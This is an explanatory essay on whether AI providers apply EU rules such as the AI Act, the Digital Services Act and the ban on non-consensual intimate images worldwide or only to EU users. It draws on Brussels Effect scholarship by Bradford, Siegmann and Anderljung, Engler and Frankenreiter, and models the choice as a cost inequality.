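# Do AI providers behave differently by user location? What the cookie-notice evidence predicts for regional AI safety rules

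## What it means for an AI provider to treat regions differently

AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or offer them to users, mostly run one service for many countries. Governments regulate that service, but most of a government's authority stops near its own border. So when the European Union requires something of chatbots, a provider in California has to decide whether to also apply that requirement to its users in Brazil, Japan and California.

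An AI provider can respond to a regional rule in three ways. For example, since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A provider can show that notice to everyone, show it only to people who seem to be in the EU, or withhold the chatbot from the EU by launching late there or not at all. The second option is a form of geofencing, which means changing what a service does, or whether it is available, according to where the user appears to be. Firms can also combine these options, for instance by holding a product back for some months while engineers build an EU version.

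Sometimes a provider has nothing to decide, because its product already did what the new rule requires. A chatbot that everyone knows is an AI product may need no more than a line of text to comply. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if a product looks the same everywhere after a rule takes effect, the provider may have applied the rule everywhere, or the rule may have changed nothing.

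If firms apply one jurisdiction's strict rules everywhere, those rules can make people elsewhere safer too. If firms apply them only where required, everyone else gets what their own government requires plus whatever the company has promised voluntarily. AI rules are too new to provide much evidence of which firms will do, but there is a much longer record for cookie notices, the banners with which websites tell visitors about tracking files or ask for their consent. To test the common belief that only visitors in the EU see these notices, researchers have loaded the same sites from different countries.

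### What can differ from one region to another

"Treating regions differently" covers at least four things:

- What the model says or refuses. The same question about an election could get an answer in one country and a polite refusal in another.
- Whether the provider offers the product, or a particular feature of it, and how soon.
- The contract, including the minimum age and whether the provider may train future models on the user's conversations.
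- What the provider discloses about its models, either to the public or to a regulator.

A provider's launch dates, privacy terms and refusals can vary by region independently of one another. A provider could run the same model with the same refusals in Paris and Chicago under quite different privacy terms. A late European launch, the kind of difference that makes the news, is therefore poor evidence of whether refusals also differ.

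Regional differences also vary in how easily an outsider can see them. Anyone can check whether an app is on sale in Spain. Comparing terms of service across regions takes longer, and comparing which requests a model refuses requires an experiment. If a provider publishes a disclosure for Europeans, people elsewhere can read it too, but a disclosure sent only to a regulator in Brussels normally isn't made public.

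### The model layer and the product layer

A chatbot is a trained model with software around it. The model layer is the behaviour that training has put into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights are the same for every user of that model. The product layer is what the provider adds around the model, such as filters, hidden instructions, age checks and settings, which engineers can switch on and off by region.

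*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers of systems with other purposes must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives examples at both the model layer, such as cleaning the training data and refusal training, and the product layer, such as runtime guardrails, content filters and usage restrictions.

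Suppose one provider relies on refusal training, in which engineers give the model many requests to undress someone in a photograph and reward it for declining. The trained model declines in both Warsaw and Denver because it is the same model. Another provider relies on a filter that inspects each request before it reaches the model, and its engineers can set the filter to run only for accounts in the EU. If they do, both providers may have met the same legal duty, but only the first has changed anything for the user in Denver. The preamble also leaves providers free to develop the underlying capability. The ban concerns putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

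The layers are less separate than this suggests. A provider could train separate weights for each region, though it would then have to train, test and run an additional model. More commonly, the layers interact. The product can add the user's location, such as Germany, to the model's hidden instructions, and the model may have learned to answer differently when they include it. The model's behaviour can therefore vary by region even when its weights are the same everywhere.

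When a provider publishes its model's weights for download, its regional filters aren't included, because whoever downloads the model builds their own product layer or does without one. The EU's preamble makes some allowance for this, since what counts as a reasonable corrective measure depends on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open source.

### How a provider guesses where a user is

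Geofencing needs a location, and a provider rarely has one for certain. It has signals:

- the IP address, the number that identifies the user's internet connection and that commercial databases map to a country
- the country on the account, which the user often typed in
- the country of the bank that issued the payment card
- the region of the app store from which the user downloaded the app
- the country code of the phone number that the user gave at sign-up

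Each of these signals records something slightly different, and most reflect where the user was in the past. Consider a Brazilian student on exchange in Lisbon. Her account, card, app store and phone number all point to Brazil, because she set them up there. On the university's wifi, her IP address is Portuguese. When she leaves the building and her phone switches to its Brazilian SIM card, the address may become Brazilian again even though she is still in the EU, because mobile operators often route roaming traffic through the home network. A user can create the same mismatch deliberately with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in a country the user chooses. An employer can also create it by routing all its offices' internet traffic through one city.

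Many people use a model through an app that another developer built on the provider's programming interface, which makes it harder for the provider to tell where they are. The provider sees the developer's server, which may be in Virginia, and the developer's billing address. It doesn't know the user's location unless the developer passes it on.

The effect of a geofence therefore depends on which signal the provider uses. A block by IP address stops a tourist but lets a VPN user through. A rule based on the account country usually lets the tourist through and stops the VPN user. Providers can also require several signals to agree, but this annoys honest customers like the student.

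The language of a prompt and the country it mentions are both easy to confuse with the user's location. A model can answer a question differently in Turkish than in English because it learned from different texts in each language. That difference would affect someone writing in Turkish from Toronto but not someone writing in English from Istanbul. The country a prompt mentions can also differ from the user's location and language, as when someone in Berlin asks in English about gun law in Texas. A good answer to that question depends on Texas law wherever the user is.

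The text a model receives includes the prompt's language and any country the prompt names, but it includes the user's IP address only if the provider's software adds it. An experimenter who sends prompts in ten languages from one location in Boston may therefore learn a lot about the model, but can't test for geofencing this way.

### The EU rules that matter here

Cookie notices grew out of two EU laws. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, as amended in 2009, requires websites to obtain consent before storing or reading files on a visitor's device, unless the file is strictly necessary for something the visitor asked for, such as a shopping basket. The directive uses the definition of consent in general data protection law, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightened in May 2018. Consent now has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the visitor has to do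 something to express it, so a pre-ticked box is no longer enough. Neither law requires a banner, but websites adopted them as a simple way to ask for consent and record the answer. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a wider EU proposal on data and privacy rules was still going through the legislature in July 2026.

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's main law on AI, and it applies in stages. The rules that affect large providers most directly cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies use to build their own products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers of these models must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers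 of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control over the AI.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's AI Act help desk, its AI Office can now request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office describes talks with providers as its first resort, but the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests as early as 24 August 2026.

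The chatbot notice that opened this section comes from a different part of the Act, the transparency rules, which also started to apply on 2 August 2026. Those rules also require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems have been delayed. These cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The rules for sensitive uses were due in August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial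 Intelligence* announcement gives the same two dates, for "stand-alone" systems and for those embedded in products. For now, one can at most observe how firms prepare for the high-risk rules, because the rules do not yet bind them.

The last law is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines and puts its heaviest duties on the largest. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to minors, to users' mental well-being and to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates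 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover. The user figure also provides a little evidence about geofencing, because a provider that can report its monthly users in the EU has some way of sorting users by region.

It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web, and that the 159 million search users are only some of ChatGPT's European users. They see an argument that OpenAI must assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to the search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may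 not. So a safety measure that OpenAI takes because of this law could be limited to some of ChatGPT's functions as well as to the EU.

### Laws that reach abroad by themselves

None of these laws applies only to European companies. In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf warns that people use the phrase "Brussels effect" loosely for several things, two of which are easy to confuse. First, a law can state that it covers companies outside the EU when their actions have effects inside it. The GDPR does this, and Greenleaf counts two such provisions in the AI Act. Second, a company can choose to extend an EU rule to the rest of its business, where no law requires it. This is the de facto Brussels Effect.

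Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they offer AI systems on the European market, or if organisations in the EU use the output. For example, if a company in Texas uses AI to rank job applicants and emails the rankings to an employer in Munich, the Act can cover the company even if its website blocks European visitors and it never sees a German IP address.

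But when the same company ranks applicants for an employer in Chicago, and nobody in the EU uses the result, the Act does not apply. The company may still give the Chicago employer the version it built for Munich, perhaps because maintaining two versions is a nuisance. Only its conduct in Chicago can show whether the European rule has spread by choice, because in Munich the law requires it to comply.

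## The case that one region's strict rule changes the product everywhere

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia Law School, made the best-known argument that companies choose to apply European rules outside Europe. Bradford introduced it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated it more briefly in *Exporting Standards* (2014). The argument builds on an American precedent that scholars call the California Effect. California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. Manufacturers must meet those rules to sell there, and if making everything to one standard is cheaper, buyers in Ohio also get products that meet them.

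Bradford claims that the EU does the same to the rest of the world, without needing treaties or threats. Companies would often prefer a laxer rule, but they comply in Europe because giving up European customers would cost more than complying. They comply elsewhere because a second version would cost more than it saved. When Bradford's conditions hold, the strictest large regulator sets the standard, contrary to the common worry that global trade pushes every country towards the weakest rules.

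Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a draft.

### Bradford's five conditions

By Bradford's account, a rule spreads this way only if five things are true of the jurisdiction and the product.

1. The jurisdiction has a large market. What counts is its size relative to a company's other sales. US carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles had little effect on them. Japanese and Korean carmakers had a strong presence there, and they adjusted.
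2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of toy safety. The standards on paper are similar in the US and Europe, but there have been ten times as many recalls of Chinese toys in the EU.
3. It prefers strict rules. Until the 1980s the US set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them. The EU has since become the stricter of the two in those fields, partly because its regulators may act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified the risk.
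4. It regulates inelastic targets, which here means people or things that can't move away to escape the rule. Shoppers in Lyon will not emigrate over food labelling. Traders could respond to an EU tax on financial transactions by doing their business outside the EU, so a tax like that would be hard to export.
5. The product is non-divisible: making different versions for different markets is impossible, or costs more than it is worth. Dow Chemical announced that everything it made would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was for sale.

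Market size, regulatory capacity, strict rules and inelastic targets explain why a company complies in Europe, but not why it would do the same in Brazil. In the 2021 interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said non-divisibility "does the most analytical work in the theory", because it explains why some companies follow one rule everywhere while others take advantage of laxer rules where they can.

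Sometimes the law prevents companies from splitting a product by region. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal, but the companies couldn't merge only in the US. In other cases the obstacle is technical. Bradford's example was Google, which had to adjust its practices globally because it had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe. However, later research on privacy policies found that many companies treated Europeans separately.

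Cost is often the obstacle to making a separate product for each region. An American farmer who grows genetically modified crops for the home market and other varieties for Europe has to deal with pollen drifting between fields. The farmer and everyone who handles the harvest also need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, plus a way to trace each crop from the farm to the consumer. Some farmers have decided that this isn't worth the trouble and grow only varieties that the EU has approved.

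Other companies could split their product but choose not to. Bradford mentions firms that want one global brand, and firms that can't risk telling customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

Bradford also describes cases in which the effect fails. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so they could vary release dates, content and prices. Carmakers use different technology to meet different regions' emission standards. An employer who must pay a European minimum wage in Europe has no reason to pay it elsewhere, since a uniform wage saves almost nothing.

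The GDPR, the most cited digital example, is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks. Greenleaf points out that much of its reputation for global influence comes from foreign legislatures copying it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, names Brazil's data protection law of 2020 and California's of 2018 as laws the GDPR inspired. Now that Brazil has such a law, a company that gives Brazilians European-style rights may only be complying with Brazilian law.

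### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected of the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their report in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that companies would extend parts of the Act beyond the EU, and that large US technology companies with "high-risk" systems were the most likely to do so.

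Part of their reasoning follows Bradford. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, which gives companies a strong reason to stay. They thought most firms would pay the extra cost of the Act. The Commission had estimated that it would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

They also thought it helped that a few multinational companies dominate the industry. If all of them sell the compliant product everywhere, none of them is at a disadvantage. Google, Facebook and other large firms had already done something similar by applying an EU code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

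Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful addition to the theory concerns when two versions of an AI system diverge. A developer settles on a design, gathers data, trains a model, often adjusts it for a particular use, tests it, and puts it behind an interface. A rule about what the screen displays affects only the last step, so the developer can keep one model and change the interface for Europe. A rule about training data causes what they call early forking, because it affects an early step and a developer who wants two versions has to repeat everything that follows.

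When European rules on driver assistance changed, for example, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere alone. It could make a separate European version after the cars were built, but a farmer who grows genetically modified crops for other markets has to keep the European crop separate from planting onward.

Splitting a product into regional versions early in development is particularly expensive for AI because most of a model's cost comes before the first customer uses it. Serving one more customer is comparatively cheap, and more users can mean more data to improve the product. A company that trains a separate European model pays that upfront cost twice and divides its users between two models.

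The authors then went through the draft Act and judged which parts would spread.

| System or rule | Would companies extend it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and some other products already under EU safety law | Likely | Firms tend to sell one device worldwide, and repeating the safety studies is very expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance may require changes to training |
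| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | International platforms are costly to split, but the rules might make the software perform worse |
| Legal software and biometric identification | Perhaps | Customers may treat EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Credit scoring, critical infrastructure and most government uses | Unlikely | These markets are already regional |
| Notices that a chatbot is an AI | Weakly, unless customers value them | A firm can add or remove a notice by region |
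| Outright bans | Mostly unlikely | Firms would just not offer the product in the EU |

For general-purpose models, they saw several ways in which EU requirements could reach the provider. Legislators might add such models to the Act, as they later did. A customer building a hiring tool on a model might demand compliance in the contract, because it is hard to build a compliant tool on a non-compliant model. The provider might want a reputation for compliance, or might sell a high-risk product of its own. But a provider could also avoid high-risk uses altogether. In its guidelines for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI told customers not to use the model to help decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

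They also thought companies would often extend the less visible requirements to other regions. A company that has written documentation for European regulators can give it to customers elsewhere at little extra cost. A company that sets up a risk management system will probably use it for the whole business, since much of the cost is in the setup.

Even a risk system that covers only Europe could change the product elsewhere. If it reveals a fault in a product that is also sold in the US, an American court might decide that the company had good reason to know about the fault there too, so the company may prefer to fix it for everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung add, as speculation, that this legal risk could instead lead some companies to create separate products and risk teams, so that a fault in the European product would not count against the American one.

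A requirement to use regional training data would work against the effect. The draft said that training data should take account of where a company intended the system to be used. If regulators read this as a demand for European data, companies would need a European model anyway, and would have less reason to sell it elsewhere.

Most of these predictions are still untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to measure the Act's influence and expected it to be smaller than the GDPR's. By then the US government was pushing back against EU digital rules, and the Commission was considering a pause. The postponement that followed shows that strictness, one of Bradford's conditions, can weaken under political pressure.

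### The firm's choice as an inequality

In Siegmann and Anderljung's framing, a company sells one version of its product or two, depending on which earns it more profit outside the EU. With one version, that profit is the revenue from selling the EU-compliant product outside the EU, minus the running costs of compliance for those customers. With two, it is the revenue from a product that doesn't comply with EU rules, minus the cost of meeting other countries' rules and of maintaining a second product.

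A simpler form puts the costs that grow with the number of outside users on one side and the costs of having a second version on the other. Let

- N be the number of users outside the region
- k be the net yearly cost, per outside user, of extending the rule to them, after subtracting whatever those users value in it
- F be the yearly cost of keeping two versions.

One version is then cheaper when

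N × k < F

The cost k includes every expense that grows with the number of users, such as content moderation. According to one 2021 report, Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. k also includes the revenue the company loses if the compliant product is slower or refuses more requests. F covers a second round of training, testing and documentation where the rule requires it, and the cost of telling users apart by location. Siegmann and Anderljung expected telling users apart to cost little, because they thought regulators would accept a good-faith check such as the user's IP address.

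As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider has 500 million users outside the EU, and extending an EU rule to them would cost a net $0.10 per user, or $50 million, a year. If the rule requires an on-screen notice, keeping two versions of the product might cost only $1 million a year, so the provider shows the notice only in the EU. But if the rule changes how the provider trains the model, keeping two versions might cost $300 million a year. Extending the rule is then cheaper, so the provider gives users everywhere the model trained to meet it.

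With N and k the same in both cases, F decides the outcome. But ten cents a year is a lot for a line of text, so the decision about the notice is closer than the example suggests. At a tenth of a cent per user, extending the notice beyond the EU would cost $500,000, and the provider would show it to everyone. If users outside the EU like the notice, k is negative, and the provider gains by extending it however small F is. Both the notice and the second version cost very little, so a modest shift in what customers think of the notice could change the decision, which is why Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure about chatbot notices.

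Customers' views could matter for more expensive rules too. Crum argues that AI companies can't create enough trust in their products without regulation. If customers in Canada or Kenya prefer a model that meets a public standard, k is lower than the engineering costs alone would imply.

The provider's size also matters. A small company with 5 million users outside the EU would pay only $500,000 to extend the rule to them at ten cents each. If a second version cost the same $1 million, the company would show everyone the notice that its larger rival shows only to Europeans. Crum doubts that the AI market will be as concentrated as the market for internet platforms. By this arithmetic, providers in a market with many small companies could extend more rules, provided they stay in Europe.

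The provider's third option is to leave the region. P is its yearly profit there before it pays anything for the rule, and C is the yearly cost of complying there. A provider that stays must also either extend the rule or keep two versions, so it leaves when P is less than C plus the cheaper of N × k and F. In the training example, the cheaper of those is $50 million. If complying inside the EU cost another $100 million, also an invented figure, the provider would need at least $150 million of European profit to stay. If it leaves, its users elsewhere keep the product they had.

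### Market size and the cost of a second version

The size of the EU market mainly affects P, since a larger market makes leaving more expensive. It isn't a separate term in N × k < F, but it has a smaller effect through N, since a provider with more of its users in the EU has fewer outside it. A provider that stays can still confine a cheap notice to Europe, however many Europeans it serves. Bradford makes much the same point against earlier scholars, who had treated market size as the best guide to a country's influence over global rules. We have good reason to expect a large AI provider to comply in Europe if it can't afford to leave, but we can expect it to comply elsewhere only if we also have reason to think that F is high.

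F can change over time. Bradford noted in 2014 that technology companies have an incentive to find ways to divide products they can't yet divide. For AI, however, rising training costs also push F up. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. At that price, the provider in the example would have trained a second model for Europe rather than spend $50 million a year extending the rule. Leading models now cost far more to train, so for rules that do require separate training, the argument is stronger than it was when they wrote.

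However, a rule about a model's behaviour may not require separate training. Siegmann and Anderljung call it "largely an empirical question" how far a developer can shape a finished model by training it a little further or by filtering its output. Suppose the provider in the example can satisfy the regulator with a filter that runs only for European accounts and costs $5 million a year. F is then $5 million instead of $300 million, and the provider has no reason to pay $50 million to extend the rule.

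The provider has some control over F because it has some choice about how to comply. The more expensive it is to fork early, the harder its engineers will look for a way to fork late. How much choice the provider has depends on the wording of the rule. A provider can't use a filter to comply with a rule about which data may go into training. The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images allows more choice, because a provider can put its safeguards in either the model layer or the product layer.

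## The case that firms keep a rule inside the region that made it

People who doubt that European AI rules will spread mostly accept the logic of the Brussels Effect, but they think a second version of software usually costs too little for that logic to apply. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued this about the AI Act in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022). Like Siegmann and Anderljung, he was judging a draft of the law.

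### Engler's forecast, category by category

Engler expected the rules to spread furthest in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and industrial machinery. Manufacturers must pass an EU assessment to sell these products there, and the Act adds checks on the AI inside them. Many manufacturers will build the European version for everyone, because a factory that makes two versions needs something like two conveyor belts and two rounds of testing.

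But Engler doubted that the EU would set those rules alone. The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies, which have worked closely with international ones for decades. A Japanese maker of robotic arms can therefore help write the standard it will later have to meet. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, another think tank, sees these close ties as a source of European influence. He notes in *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (Competition Policy International, 2025) that 81% of the standards set by CENELEC, one of the European bodies, are identical to global ones.

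For AI used in hiring, education or credit, Engler expected firms to follow the Act mainly in Europe, unless the system was part of an international platform. A developer of hiring software builds many models for different jobs and often different languages. Only some of them assess people in the EU, and the developer can follow the Act for those alone. It might keep logs for all of them, because code that records what a model does is easy to reuse. But human oversight and quality management cost money for each model, and Engler thought many firms wouldn't pay for them where no regulator could check.

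Online platforms were Engler's main exception. LinkedIn recommends candidates and places job advertisements using data from its whole network, so its engineers can't easily isolate a European model. Engler expected changes to how those models work, and the accompanying documentation, to apply more or less everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that this holds only for requirements that change the system's foundations. LinkedIn could add human reviewers or filter a model's output just for Europe.

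Software that a multinational uses to manage its staff is harder to classify. The vendor might make the whole product comply, so that clients can use it in any office, or it might charge more for use in the EU.

Engler, otherwise the sceptic, expected chatbot notices to spread to most websites, because adding a line that says "this is an AI" is trivial and gives companies no reason to build a separate chatbot for Europeans. Phone apps were different, because companies such as Domino's and Starbucks often publish separate apps for separate countries already and could add the notice only to the European ones. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure about websites, because hiding the line outside the EU is just as trivial. They suggested looking at a 2018 Californian law that requires large websites to disclose bots. Some commentators had expected it to change websites across the US, but nobody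 had published an evaluation by 2022.

The Brookings paper doesn't cover the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and they don't fit neatly into Engler's categories. All users share the same model, as they share LinkedIn's network, but the product built on it can vary by country, as a restaurant chain's app can.

### What Engler and Anderljung disagreed about in public

Engler and Markus Anderljung debated the question online on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung hosted the debate, and its transcript is *Policy Debate* (2022). Early on, Anderljung wondered whether they differed only in how they summarised the same view.

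They did agree that making two versions of a medical device is expensive. Anderljung took this as a likely case of the Brussels Effect. Engler pointed out that the US makes more medical technology than any other country and that the EU is its biggest export market. American firms and officials therefore already follow the European standards closely and help shape them. Engler admitted that whether this counts as a Brussels Effect is partly a matter of definition.

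Their disagreement about hiring software was more factual. Engler said that many vendors already build a separate model for each job posting at each client, so one more variation costs little. Anderljung's example was the software that assigns rides to Uber drivers. A European rule would probably change that software everywhere if Uber uses one system worldwide, but probably not if it already runs different systems in different markets. Engler said much the same about Uber, and neither of them knew whether it uses one system or several.

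Anderljung and Engler differed most over general-purpose models. Anderljung thought it plausible that these would eventually need their own rules, and that the EU's member states were moving in the right direction. Engler called the member states' proposal "deeply confused" and wanted most of the responsibility to fall on the company that uses a model for something risky, such as screening job applicants. Who is responsible also affects whether firms apply a rule outside the EU. In discussing legal liability, Siegmann and Anderljung noted that firms are less likely to extend a rule if only the companies that deploy a model respond to it, because those companies make their changes late and can cheaply confine them to one region. The final Act also put duties on the model's developer, so firms are more likely to extend its rules than they would have been under Engler's approach.

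Engler conceded that firms might keep records the European way everywhere, and that global platforms would struggle to run two versions of an algorithm. Anderljung conceded that separate versions become much cheaper if a firm can comply by changing the filter on a model's output. Both thought the EU was too keen to be first.

### Worldwide adoption doesn't show that separation is expensive

If a provider applies a European rule to everyone, that doesn't show that treating Europeans separately would have cost too much. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter explains why in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022).

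In Frankenreiter's example, one company makes all the widgets for two neighbouring jurisdictions, Columbiana and East Atlantica, using a plastic that some people consider a health hazard. East Atlantica then passes a law requiring steel, which costs more, while Columbiana still allows plastic. If making both kinds is expensive, the company may sell steel widgets in Columbiana too, even though people there don't want to pay for them. Frankenreiter calls this a cost-based California Effect. But if enough people in Columbiana are willing to pay more for steel, the company will sell steel widgets there even if making both kinds costs nothing extra.

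Stores in Columbiana stock steel widgets whether cost or demand drives the company's decision, but the reason affects who gains and how long the change lasts. If cost drives it, customers in Columbiana may pay for protection they didn't ask for, whereas if demand drives it, they get something they wanted. A company that is only following demand can go back to plastic, or sell both, as soon as demand changes.

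If people in Columbiana wanted steel all along, why did the company wait for a law? Frankenreiter suggests the law may help buyers tell good widgets from bad ones, or may draw attention to a danger they hadn't thought about. Or perhaps sales in Columbiana alone could never have paid for a steel production line, but the company can profitably use one for both places once East Atlantica's law has forced it to build one. This last explanation could apply to AI safety work with high upfront costs, such as developing a new way to test models.

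Firms may also extend a rule worldwide to protect their reputation. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would offer its new GDPR protections worldwide, and people often cite this as proof of the Brussels Effect. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, that Facebook was then in the middle of a scandal over the use of its users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It had good reason to reassure customers and regulators, regardless of what two privacy policies would have cost. Large companies may also hope that a voluntary promise will persuade legislators at home that they don't need a new law. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend European privacy rights, presumably because their customers care a lot about privacy.

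In the inequality N × k < F, all these motives reduce k, the net cost of extending the rule to each user outside the region, but they are no evidence about F, the cost of keeping two versions. Comparing firms of different sizes can separate the explanations. Frankenreiter found that large American websites extended strict rules more often than small ones, the opposite of what we should see if F were decisive.

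Customer demand can also give a firm reason to keep a rule local. Meyers argues in Competition Policy International that companies risk their reputation if they give only Europeans something good, but that when an EU rule annoys people, the risk comes from applying it elsewhere. After EU competition cases, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed shopping sites, but both companies limited the changes to the EU. These cases concerned competition rather than safety, but if an EU safety rule made a chatbot refuse more requests, that could also annoy users and give the provider a commercial reason to limit the refusals to Europe.

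### Why a second version of software is cheap

In the 1990s, some scholars argued that regulating the internet would subject websites to every country's law at once. Frankenreiter explains that this view is now obsolete because technology for locating users has improved and most jurisdictions leave an online service alone if it has taken reasonable steps to keep their residents out.

Once a service has located a user, engineers can use a feature switch to vary what it does. The program checks a setting, such as the account's region, before it runs a function. Engineers can change the setting on the company's servers without users installing a new version. Software companies already use these switches to try a feature on a few users or turn it off when it goes wrong, so a regional rule may only need one more setting.

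Many website owners don't have to write the switch themselves. Vendors sell consent tools that show a cookie notice, record the visitor's answer and let the owner choose which countries' visitors see the notice. The vendor builds the regional option once and spreads the cost over all its customers. F can then be tiny even for a small company, which weakens the prediction that small companies will extend a rule beyond its region when their larger rivals don't.

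Facebook's worldwide promise about facial recognition shows how easily a company can make exceptions. According to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if users turned it on. This was true for users in the EU, but Facebook had switched it on automatically for many Americans.

Maintaining separate regional versions also tends to cost less with practice. An AI provider that has built a way to sort users by location for one European rule can use it again for the next. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that a company that already runs separate versions will probably keep doing so, because extending a new rule to other regions would mean upgrading those versions too.

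This argument is weaker for structural changes. Frankenreiter accepts that a company can easily offer a legal right, such as the right to have data deleted, only to Europeans, but will find it harder to limit a change in a website's structure to them. For an AI provider, retraining the model is closer to a structural change, while adding a notice or a filter is closer to offering a legal right.

### Political pressure to keep European rules in Europe

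Since 2025, American companies have also had a political reason to keep foreign rules from affecting their American users. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. According to the FTC, they included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all of which develop AI models. Ferguson warned that the companies might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' data security to satisfy foreign governments. He named the EU's Digital Services Act as one source of pressure.

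FTC chairman Ferguson also warned about the mechanism behind the Brussels Effect. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes him as saying that foreign governments might count on the fact that companies "have an incentive to simplify their operations" by applying uniform policies. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Skadden, write in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* that applying a policy designed for a foreign law to American users could count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

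The letter is a warning, not a court ruling, and it concerned speech and encryption. It gives a provider little reason to withhold safety documentation from Americans or to test a model less carefully for them. The risk is greater if the provider applies a European speech restriction to Americans, such as a limit on what a chatbot may say about an election. For rules of that kind, the letter increases k, because serving Americans the European version now carries a legal risk.

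It is less clear how many firms have acted on this pressure. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that some American firms responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services or making special European versions, but it names no companies.

### The reply: two versions bring risks of their own

A company that runs two versions will sometimes give a user the wrong one, an error it would avoid by giving everyone the compliant version. For example, an American subscriber who flies to Rome may keep the American version if the provider goes by the country on the account. If a provider has 100 million users in the EU and locates 99% of them correctly (both figures are invented), a million people there get the version that doesn't comply.

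Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the cost of sorting users depends on both the price of the technology and the penalty for mistakes. They expected regulators to be forgiving. If regulators are strict, providers will have to pay for more accurate checks, and F will rise. The most serious breaches of the AI Act carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A provider also can't fully control where people use its system's output, and the Act can apply to output used in the EU.

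Firms may also prefer one engineering process. According to the same article in The Brussels Times, separate systems of AI governance may be too complex, risky and inefficient for global companies. AI providers replace their models every few months, and if they trained two versions, they would have to test and document each release twice. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that firms in industries that replace products often would be more likely to keep a single version.

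The article also cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and the largest group of these is American. This shows that foreign companies take the Act seriously, but it is weak evidence that they apply it at home, since many must comply with it for their European business.

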